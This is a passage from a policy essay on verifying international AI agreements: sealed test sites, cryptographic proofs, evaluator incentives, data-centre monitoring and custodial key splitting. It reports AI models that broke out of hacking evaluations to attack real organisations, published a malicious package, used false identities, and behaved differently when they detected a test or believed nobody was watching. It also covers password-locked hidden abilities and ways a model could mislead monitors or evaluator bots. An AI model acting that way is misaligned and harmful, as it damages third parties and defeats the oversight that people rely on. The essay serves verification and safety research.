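Neither cryptographic method can yet replace the sealed chip for a large model, mainly because both require too much computation. Schnabl and colleagues describe existing systems for proving a model's answers as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. If a proof took a thousand times as long as the test, proving a ten-minute test would take about a week. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse expected zero-knowledge proofs to remain limited to fairly narrow uses unless researchers made important breakthroughs.

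Multiparty computation is demanding because a model does so much arithmetic. Processing one token with a model that uses all of its one trillion weights takes roughly two trillion additions and multiplications. The participants have to exchange data throughout the calculation, even if they can combine many of these steps in one message.

Two governments could still use cryptography for small parts of a test. In the biology example, the owner could commit to the model's score and then prove that it was no higher than 120 out of 200, without revealing the score. The proof would take far less computation than running the model. But the rival would need another reason to believe the score was genuine.

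### An AI model as the trusted party

Some answers still need expert judgement, but human experts remember what they read, and a foreign expert with direct access to a model's weights would learn far too much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that two countries might instead jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both trust to test their models. With direct access to the weights, the bot could run repeated experiments and even retrain the model.

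The bot could work inside an enclave next to the tested model and send out only an agreed verdict. The enclave would then erase the bot and start the next test with a fresh copy. Schnabl and colleagues similarly require their enclaves to begin each session with empty memory so that nothing carries over. The bot might also help with the "Who watches the watchers?" problem by reading the rival's secret questions and rejecting any outside the declared subject.

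Both sides would first have to trust the bot, though, and researchers cannot yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. Whoever supplied the bot's training data might have taught it to pass any model that used a certain phrase. The tested model's answers might also contain text that manipulated the bot, and a bot less capable than the tested model might not understand a dangerous answer. According to the MIRI report, the idea depends on whether such systems can become competent, trustworthy and hard to fool.

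Before relying on a candidate bot, the two governments could each take a copy and privately try to trick it with misleading answers and improper questions. However, a side that found a trick could keep it secret and use it later in a real test. The bot would be safest as an assistant that referred doubtful cases to people, at least until both sides had seen it work on public models.

### Dong Ting's argument and the American chip makers

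Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) that technical proof can reduce the need for political trust. Dong rejects the usual advice that rivals should rebuild trust before they cooperate. During the Cold War, the two sides used seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections because they did not trust each other. Dong wants Chinese and American scientists, with others from Europe and Singapore, to build the equivalent for AI. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat, tamper-evident records would show which model had run and what it had done, and cryptography would keep the weights secret.

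Dong acknowledges that, even with this, governments would still argue over red lines and the origin of the test data. Models also change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so Dong thinks verification has to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

The argument is strongest for methods that both sides can check for themselves. Each government can verify a zero-knowledge proof with its own computers and mathematicians, without trusting the other. But these methods still require too much computation to test a whole frontier model. The practical alternative is sealed hardware, and the leading products come from three American companies, Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Dong does not discuss who would make the chips.

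Dong writes that, from Beijing's perspective, a system of evaluation based on American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. The same objection applies to a system based on American companies' chips, which could expose a Chinese model's weights. If Chinese evaluators used an American-made enclave to test an American model, they would also depend on the enclave's maker to keep their questions secret and to certify that the result was real. Beijing might fear that Washington would misuse this position even if it never did, and the history of Crypto AG gives China a reason for that fear.

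American officials would have the same worry about Chinese-made enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues note that if several kinds of enclave run the same test, each participant can rely on the attestation it trusts. Running the test on both countries' hardware would therefore give the two governments a result that each could believe. However, every enclave would hold the model and the questions, so a single faulty one could leak them. A leak would hardly matter if the model and questions were already public, but if they were secret, using both countries' chips would give suppliers in both countries a chance to steal them.

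Joint design might eventually reduce this dependence. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want the designs of their secure processors to be public, and they would allow changes to the rules on the chips only if an agreed number of parties approved. American and Chinese engineers could then look for weaknesses in the same plans. The two governments would still need a factory they both trusted to build the chips as designed, or a chip simple enough for both to take samples apart and check.

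## Getting a valid result and containing the model

A sealed test can protect both sides' secrets and still produce a wrong result. The result is useful only if the evaluator tested the right model, tried hard enough to find out what it could do, and had no reason to favour one side. Testing can also be dangerous. In several hacking tests in 2026, models attacked real organisations outside the exercise.

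### Whether it is the same model

With only query access, an evaluator cannot be sure which model is answering. If the testing site holds the weights, fingerprinting both the weights and the code solves much of this problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends checking that both match those the owner uses in training or deployment. The code matters because a model with the same weights can do much more if the code gives it better tools or more time to reason.

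The rival also needs to know what the owner's chips run after the test. Harack and colleagues suggest a registry that lists each model's fingerprint, maker and test results, and the computing power used to train it. Chips could log every model they load, and inspectors could compare the log with the registry. But the log would probably be only as secure as the chip's secret key.

A timed challenge might be harder to cheat. The rival would send the owner's chips a random problem that only a chip with the declared model already in memory could solve quickly, perhaps within 50 milliseconds. Loading a different model takes seconds or longer, so a chip running something else would answer too late. The neutral site would later check the answers against its own copy. The rival would have to challenge all the declared chips at once, or one chip could answer for another. The challenge would not cover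 undeclared chips, and Harack and colleagues left the design of a suitable problem to future work.

An owner might also combine several models that each pass alone into a system that would fail. It is unclear which tests would catch this. Harack and colleagues suggest requiring the owner to declare how its models pass data and instructions to one another, and treating any mismatch between a model's training data and its declared use as a warning sign.

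A correct identification holds only until the model's next update. The rival can tell from the new fingerprint that the model has changed, but not whether the change matters. Updates can change a model's behavior a great deal. Anthropic (2026) ran several of its models through a simulated hacking exercise that they could solve only by breaking the exercise's rules. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1. A rival that applied the Mythos 5 result to Mythos 5.1 would have greatly overestimated that rate.

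The agreement would have to say which changes to a model require a new test. Retesting every version would be safest for the rival, but an owner that updated its model every month could not wait two months for each result. The two sides might agree on a full test for each new model, a short test for each update and an expiry date for every pass. Since an owner could spread one large change over several small updates, the short test should compare each version with the last one that passed the full test.

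### How hard the evaluator tried

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, so a pass is only as reliable as the effort testers put into finding that ability. Harack and colleagues point out that users often keep finding new abilities for months after a model's release. Evaluators have much less time. Irregular, a private company that tests models for several American developers, typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

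An outsider with only query access could miss the kind of evidence Anthropic found when it investigated its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations during hacking exercises. The models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had believed this.

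Anthropic's researchers later restarted the models from points partway through the exercises, changed the evidence they saw and examined their internal activity. The researchers now think that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their written reasoning alone. An outside evaluator could have read that reasoning if the company had shared it, and might have repeated some of the restarts. But it could not have examined the models' internal activity through queries.

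An owner can also cheat by training a model to hide a dangerous ability unless the user enters a password. Evaluators often look for hidden abilities by retraining the model slightly, which strengthens any trace of the ability in its answers, but a good enough password lock may leave no trace to strengthen. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would catch this.

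They suggest two countermeasures. Evaluators could apply the owner's training method to other data and see how capable the resulting models are. If the submitted model did much worse than expected, it might be hiding capabilities. But this would require the owner to share its training method, which it might guard as closely as the weights. Governments could instead limit models to a size slightly below the smallest that experts consider dangerous, though this would replace much of the testing with a ban.

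A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even without instructions from its owner. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5.1 and another newer model, Opus 5, took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. The company therefore could not be sure how they would behave on a real network. In another experiment, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, and an evaluator working for a rival state would be an outside observer.

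These experiments measured how the models behaved rather than how capable they were, so they don't show that any of them was sandbagging. But they are a reason to doubt a clean result, especially because Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misbehaviour this serious.

Rare behaviour is hard to find even in a model that hides nothing. Irregular says that the incidents in its tests occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000:

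- Chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 runs: 1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5 percent
- Runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it: about 30,000

A report of a pass should therefore state how many attempts the evaluator made, what access it had and which methods it used. Both governments can interpret a result like "no success in 1,000 attempts, without retraining", but not one that just says "safe".

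### Who pays, and who hears first

Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. A company that earns its money from a few developers has a reason not to embarrass them. No published account suggests that Irregular altered a result, but a rival state would still worry about the incentive.

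It would also worry about the order in which people learned of the incidents. Anthropic identified the first three on 24 July 2026, told Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July, and published its report on 30 July. Irregular waited until its customers had commented publicly before giving its own account, out of respect for their procedures. That is normal between a company and its clients, but in a test between rivals, a model's owner who hears first can use the time to prepare an explanation or put pressure on the evaluator.

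To avoid this, each government could pay half the cost into an account before the test, so that the evaluator earned the same whatever it found, and the site could send both governments the verdict at the same time. However, an evaluator can depend on developers for more than money. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government body and does not need developers' fees, but it needs their cooperation to test models without the usual filters, and they could withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

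Even without a conflict of interest, two parties may disagree about what a result means. In one of the exercises, Irregular invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website, and models attacked the website. Irregular concluded that this showed nothing particularly notable about any model, since the website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken in. Anthropic judged its own model, Opus 4.7, more harshly, calling it reckless because it had recognised that the target was real and attacked anyway. Two rival governments would have much stronger reasons to disagree about whether the test or the model was at fault.

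Chance can also cause a dispute. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The standard deviation of its score is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, so two honest tests will differ by ten tasks or more about one time in six. If the agreed limit were 50, the model could easily pass one test and fail the next. The agreement should therefore set the number of runs and the margin for error in advance.

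The agreement should also specify who repeats a disputed test and what happens to the model in the meantime. If the owner has to wait, the rival gains from every dispute. If the owner can release the model immediately, the ruling may come too late. A short deadline for the repeat test would limit both problems, as long as the second evaluator could start at once with the same fingerprinted model and the records of the first test.

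Anthropic has brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate Anthropic's own incidents. Their agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend. An investigator acting for two governments would need the right to continue without the model owner's consent.

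### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This would give the evaluators much more access than an ordinary test. They would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.

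Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. People who watched a model's training could notice updates as they happened, would be more likely to spot a password lock, and could learn elicitation techniques from the staff.

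A rival state could not rely on such evaluators in the same way. A company that admits them voluntarily can presumably remove them, and its home government could forbid them from sharing what they learn. China could not expect to send its own evaluators either, since the same access would let them learn how to build a competing model. Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate first and has argued that slower AI development must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

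Their reports could still be useful to Beijing as one source among several, particularly if they sometimes embarrassed the company. The reports would be more credible if the law required the access and punished false reporting. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. But Beijing would depend on American officials and courts to enforce even a strict law.

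### The escapes of 2026

The incidents had different causes. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an agent in OpenAI's case exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, while configuration errors led to the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. ComplexDiscovery also counted a case from China, in which Moonshot AI's test allowed too many outside connections.

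| How the model reached the internet | Whose model | What might have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| It exploited an unknown flaw | OpenAI | A second barrier outside the test environment |
| Somebody left a connection open by mistake | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | A check of every connection before each run |
| The list of permitted connections was too broad | Moonshot AI | A shorter list |
| The evaluator allowed access on purpose | Anthropic, OpenAI | Narrower access and live monitoring |

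All the cases in the second row involved Irregular. Meta said a "misconfiguration by Irregular" had given its Muse Spark model internet access, Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. A person familiar with the OpenAI and Anthropic cases said instead that the companies involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during another test run by Irregular, according to a report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Rivals that relied on one evaluator could likewise all suffer from the same mistake.

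Anthropic reported three cases in July. The one with the most serious impact involved Opus 4.7, which got into a company's database, but Anthropic was more concerned by the behaviour of Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the public repository removed it. None of the models in these three cases copied itself out of the test. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a fourth, from January, which it discovered in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

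AISI's incident was different because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained such actions, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. The activity began on 25 July. The institute's security staff noticed it on 28 July, contained it within about an hour, and have found no evidence of resulting harm.

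One agent also left public messages that later agents found and used. This affects the score's validity as well as containment, because runs that share information are no longer independent measurements.

### What the host would owe

If a foreign model attacked a hospital's network from a neutral test site, the victims would probably turn to the host government first. No treaty appears to deal specifically with such an attack. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In practice, this duty mostly requires reasonable care, so a host that had checked its connections and stopped the attack quickly might owe nothing. The case against the host would be stronger if its own officials had run the test, since a state is responsible for what its agencies do.

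Space law is stricter. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches an object, or allows a launch from its territory, must pay for damage on the ground even if it is not at fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canadian territory in 1978. A similar rule for AI tests would give victims a clear claim, but few small states would agree to host if they had to bear the whole loss. The two rivals could pay into a compensation fund before the first test.

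Victims also need prompt warning. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the break-ins when Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. AISI told GitHub, the software platform its agents had used, and worked with it to remove what they had left behind. A neutral host should have to warn victims and both rivals within hours. Without a warning, Washington might mistake an attack by a Chinese model from a site in Singapore for an attack by China. The US–China incident channel would be useful here.

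An American owner might face further conditions at home. In a letter about the Meta incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. If Congress adopted such rules and applied them abroad, American companies could use only hosts that complied.

### How containment conflicts with secrecy and realism

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside evaluators' hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them under new conditions. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and evaluators must verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test.

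A sealed neutral site could meet the first condition more easily than most, since a site that holds the weights needs no outside connection. But the other conditions conflict with its secrecy:

- Monitoring means reading what the site is supposed to hide. A program inside the sealed machines could do this if both sides had approved its code, but the model might mislead it. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. However, one that examines a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real.
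- An investigation needs records. Anthropic found its January incident only because it still had the transcripts in August. A site that deletes everything after each test could not do the same. It could keep encrypted records that open only with keys from both rivals, but the secrets would then remain in the host's building for longer.
- The owner cannot confirm that secret tasks have solutions. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the agent conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. A rival could guard against this by solving its own tasks first, but the owner would have to take its word for that.

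Closing the connection also makes some tests less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. AISI had allowed it so that agents could download tools. A sealed site could store those tools in advance, but if the model recognised imitation websites, it would again know it was being tested.

The loss from testing without internet access would be small for a biology test with written questions or a search for flaws in a program supplied by the rival. It would be greatest for a long hacking campaign that depended on deceiving real people. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. If the two rivals allowed any access at a neutral site, the host would need the power to cut the connection immediately, even if that left the test unfinished.

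## Dividing the role among several parties, or doing without it

A single host can ruin a test by leaking the model or refusing to run it. The rivals could divide the job so that no party could do either alone. They could also do without an intermediary, which puts fewer secrets at risk but leaves each side with weaker evidence about the other's models.

### Splitting a secret among custodians

Suppose an owner leaves an encrypted copy of its model in neutral territory between tests. Anyone with the key could read it, so the owner divides the key among three custodians in different countries, a method called secret sharing. In a simplified example, the key is the number 7. The owner picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The custodians receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), one each. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key,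 7, where it crosses x = 0. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one custodian alone cannot work out the key. To make all three custodians necessary, the owner uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

Some invented numbers show the difference between the two rules. Each custodian betrays its piece with probability 0.1, and refuses to supply it for a legitimate test with probability 0.1. If the custodians act independently, the chances are:

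- Betrayal when any two can open the secret: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028
- Betrayal when all three are necessary: 0.1³ = 0.001
- A blocked test when all three are necessary: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

With a single custodian, the chance of betrayal and the chance of a blocked test would both be 0.1. The two-of-three rule lowers both to 0.028, because either failure takes two custodians. The owner would usually prefer to require all three, since a blocked test does it little harm unless it needs the result before it can release the model. The rival would prefer two of three because it wants the test to happen.

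These betrayal risks are much too low if the custodians share a weakness. Suppose all three store their pieces on chips from the same maker, and there is a 0.05 chance that the maker extracts every piece. The risk of betrayal rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 0.077 under the two-of-three rule, and to about 0.051 when all three pieces are required. The stricter rule still blocks 27 percent of tests but no longer adds much protection.

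Custodians who share a patron create a similar problem. Suppose two of the custodians depend on the same state, which has a 0.1 chance of making both of them betray the secret and otherwise leaves both loyal. The two-of-three rule is then no safer than a single custodian. If all three custodians are needed to reveal the secret, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, ten times the risk with three independent custodians.

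If each rival names a custodian, as the two sides did in Korea, the owner has to assume that the rival's nominee would give the rival its piece of the secret. If any two of the three pieces are enough to recover the secret, its safety then depends entirely on the neutral custodian. If all three are needed, the owner's nominee can protect the secret but can also block any test.

Splitting a key among custodians protects it only while it is in pieces. To run a test, they have to reassemble it, and the machine that runs the model then holds everything. Multiparty computation could avoid this but needs too much computing for a large model. Splitting is more useful for material that people rarely open, such as the records of a finished test that investigators might need later.

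The rivals can also divide the work among several countries. One could guard the building, another could supply the evaluators, and a third could judge disputes. The guards would not need to see the questions, and the judge would see secrets only in a dispute. But the evaluators would still read the model's outputs, and any of the three countries could delay the test.

### The Glass Perimeter

Naci Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes leaving the model in its owner's data centre and checking it there. Cankaya published the draft so that specialists could point out its mistakes. The design is also called the "Glass Perimeter", because signals between the two sides cross as light through glass. It would check how an owner uses a whole data centre, for instance whether the centre runs only models that have passed agreed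 tests and whether anyone uses them for banned purposes.

Each side trusts only its own electronics. Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to designing an advanced chip that both rivals could trust. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can hide a weakness in a chip by changing how the factory treats the silicon. This adds no circuits, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it.

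Both sides would need to inspect only simple parts. The simplest kind of optical splitter consists of glass fibres fused together, and it sends the same light to two places. A one-way link has a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other. An audit would go as follows:

1. The rival's device on the data centre's cables fingerprints all traffic. It may send out only the fingerprints.
2. A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends. The owner recomputes the fingerprints and would notice anything extra.
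3. The owner's equipment receives the signal and sends it on afresh, which removes messages hidden in the timing or the light itself. Another splitter lets the rival check that the owner has not changed the fingerprints.
4. The owner stores the traffic, with a list of what each part was.
5. The rival picks some fingerprints at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed room at the owner's site.
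6. The owner supplies the matching records. Separate computers in the room compare them with the fingerprints, repeat the model's work and check it against the agreed rules.
7. If the computers agree, the room releases a short verdict to both sides.

Repeating a large model's work takes fast AI chips, which the rival may not trust. Cankaya therefore proposes adding a simple device that the rival does trust. This device would send the inputs to a fast chip and compare the chip's answers with the owner's records. The fast chip would never receive the owner's answers, so it could not copy them even if it were compromised.

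Cankaya recommends putting at least three sets of computers in the room, one trusted by the owner, one by the rival and one by a third party. A neutral party would then take part in every audit, but only through computers in the owner's building. The rivals could instead use two sets and call on a neutral party only to judge a failed check. This would give the neutral party fewer chances to steal anything, but if the two sets disagreed, nobody could tell which was wrong until the neutral party arrived.

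This arrangement is better for the owner than a neutral host because the weights never leave its site. But computers that the rival built would process those weights, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged computer could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which would block the verdict. One bit per fault is too little to steal a terabyte of weights, but a single bit could answer the camouflage question. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

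The rival's secrets are less protected, because every computer in the room, including those the owner trusts, receives whatever the rival sends in. The design therefore suits published rules better than a secret set of biology questions.

Rivals can also produce random numbers without a neutral party. In the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, each side's device commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway uses the combination to overwrite parts of a message that could carry hidden signals. Neither side can steer the result, because each must commit before seeing the other's number. The agreement would have to treat a refusal to reveal as a violation; otherwise, a side that disliked the outcome could withdraw.

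### How much cheating random checks can rule out

As at the neutral site, *n* random checks all miss a fraction *p* of bad records with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent shows how much cheating a clean set of checks rules out with 95 percent confidence:

- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 checks without a failure, the rival can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the records break the rules. With 10,000 checks the limit is 0.03 percent, whatever the size of the data centre.

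However, random checks can rule out large-scale cheating but not a single dangerous conversation. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. Even one percent of that is 170 million requests. If someone used the model once to plan an attack, 10,000 random checks that day would have about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of including that request.

The rule also works only if the software detects every violation it examines. If it detected only half of them, 300 clean checks would rule out only violation rates above about 2 percent.

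False alarms cause the opposite problem. If an honest record failed one check in 10,000, a rival making 10,000 checks a day would get one false alarm a day on average. Cankaya points out that the checks deter less if a cheat can plausibly blame a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the rival treats every fault as cheating. A neutral judge could help here, though the draft leaves the procedure for investigating alarms to others.

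Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical, because the owner has to prove only a few of the model's answers. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, or about 108 proofs a day. A hundred chips, 0.05 percent of the 200,000 in the example, could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day, enough to limit cheating to about 0.028 percent.

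With such proofs, neither the rival nor a neutral party would have to supply computers for a sealed room. But frontier models have many more than 13 billion weights. The proofs also work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips round decimals as they calculate, so a proof might not reproduce the original answer exactly.

### What engineers still have to build

Cankaya thinks that engineers could build the system from parts already on sale, but important pieces do not yet exist or have not been tried together:

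- Fingerprinting devices with fixed circuits instead of software. Research on such circuits is well advanced, but Cankaya knew of no commercial product.
- A filter for hidden signals that also uses fixed circuits. The most advanced one so far is a reprogrammed network switch.
- Exact repetition of a large model's work. Cankaya has done this for a small model, with software not yet designed for speed.
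- Software that can judge whether an answer broke the rules, even if text in the records is meant to mislead it.
- A safe way to install the equipment and supply it with power, since power lines can carry signals.

Training is harder to monitor than everyday use because the chips exchange far more data with one another. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, expects that devices inside a data centre would have to sample this traffic instead of recording all of it. These devices would add an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 percent to the data centre's total cost. Cankaya considers an increase of up to 10 percent politically and commercially acceptable, and less than 1 percent ideal.

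As Cankaya and colleagues explain, a device at the edge of a site makes the results of a secret computation harder to get out, but it cannot prevent the computation itself.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Because any one method may fail, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining several. The rival has to settle four questions: whether the owner's account of its computing is true, whether the work it describes follows the rules, whether its declared data centres also do undeclared work, and whether it has hidden data centres. The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four:

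| Layer | Evidence it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A signed record of the models and data that a chip used | The rival may not trust the maker, and faulty chips are hard to repair |
| Devices on network cables | Traffic that does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Power meters and other sensors | Signs of more computing than the owner declared | Imprecise |
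| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | A cheat may need only a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Signs of secret sites and plans | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

A cheat will choose the question on which it is least likely to get caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival has a 0.9 chance of catching a violation on the first three questions but only a 0.2 chance of finding a hidden data centre. The cheat will build a hidden data centre, so its chance of getting caught is 0.2. More sensors at the declared sites would not change that chance. A second, independent method with a 0.5 chance of finding hidden sites would raise the chance to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

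The layers also protect one another. Tampering with a chip requires engineers, who might reveal it, and many people work on a frontier model. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to its Gemini models. This protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the work. It would also be weaker in a country where the state can punish whistleblowers and their families.

The layers that rely on staff could start soonest because they need little new technology. Security features in chips may take longest because the owner might have to replace chips that the rival does not trust. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

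All six layers are meant to detect work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Sensors would probably miss a secret model running on a few servers, though devices on network cables and security features in chips might still detect it.

A neutral test site could supply one more kind of evidence, and the governments would still have the other kinds if its staff turned out to be dishonest. Each new group of inspectors or set of devices helps the rival, because a cheat has to get past all of them. But it may also leave the owner's secrets more exposed, since a spy needs only one source of leaks.

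### Testing without an intermediary

The two governments could also exchange evidence without giving a neutral party any secrets. Three such arrangements would tell a rival different things about different models:

| Model | Each state tests its own | Authorised auditors certify models | Each state tests the other's open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that anyone can download | The home government's report | A certificate | The rival's own results |
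| Closed commercial model | The home government's report | A certificate | Nothing |
| Unreleased model | A report, if the home government shares one | A certificate, if the owner plans to release it | Nothing |
| Military model | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing |

#### Parallel testing

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, calls for "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own models safer out of self-interest, and the two would share warnings and approaches to testing. These exchanges might cover whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control. Experts could hold the less sensitive exchanges in unofficial meetings alongside the official dialogue. Sheehan does not set out a common test, and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

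Such exchanges can also advance the other side's capabilities. Sheehan would accept this when the gain in safety is much larger, as with a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If technical details seemed too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approaches instead.

Each side gives up independent proof. Sheehan says the talks would build confidence in the other side's understanding of a risk, not in its intentions. Officials who have worked on a test can answer detailed questions about it, and such answers are hard to fake. But they could still conceal a bad result, and American officials may have no results to report, since reviews in the United States are voluntary. China requires companies to register and test models, though its early rules were mainly meant to control information online.

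#### A common standard

Mark MacCarthy, who co-wrote the Brookings commentary, also makes a more ambitious proposal in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026). He wants a neutral technical body to set standards covering the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test models against the standards before release and issue certificates. The United States could require cloud companies and websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model had a certificate before hosting it. China might set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

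MacCarthy wants to keep the two countries from banning each other's models. Companies on both sides would have a commercial reason to cooperate, since Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

This arrangement removes the neutral host, but governments would still have to trust the auditors, who would see a closed model's answers. A government that doubted the auditors' independence would also doubt their certificates. If each country authorised its own auditors, a rival would again depend on people the other government could pressure. The certificates would also not cover models that their owners never meant to release, and anyone who wanted an uncertified open model could download it from a site in another country.

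#### Tests of openly released models

A rival that downloads an open model can test it on its own computers without revealing its questions or relying on anyone else's word. It can also retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. This gives it better evidence than a report or a certificate, but only about models whose owners chose to publish them.

For now, that favours the United States, whose best models are mostly closed. According to MacCarthy, American AI companies officially bar Chinese users, but many researchers in China reach the models through foreign intermediaries. Chinese authorities have also told users to remove Anthropic's models, claiming security flaws. The American advantage may shrink, since MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed too.

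Even if Chinese evaluators had ordinary accounts with an American company, they would learn less than from downloading the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a dishonest owner might recognise the tests by their wording or the internet address they came from, and send back false answers. Tests of a public product also cannot reveal how a state uses models it keeps for itself, for example to run a large disinformation campaign.

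Open models could still make parallel testing more credible, because an American laboratory could repeat a Chinese agency's tests of them, much as it could check Singapore's work. Matching results would show that the agency was competent, but they would be weak evidence of its honesty, because it would know which of its reports the Americans could check.

#### Keeping the weights at home

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security, believes that neither side needs to share its model weights. Parallel testing and certification can both work without sharing the weights of closed models, and the weights of open models are already public. But a rival without the weights still cannot be sure which model the owner tested or what might be hidden in it.

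The Glass Perimeter could ease some of these doubts while keeping the weights in the owner's building. But the weights would pass through computers the rival built, so the two governments would first have to agree on whether that counts as sharing them.
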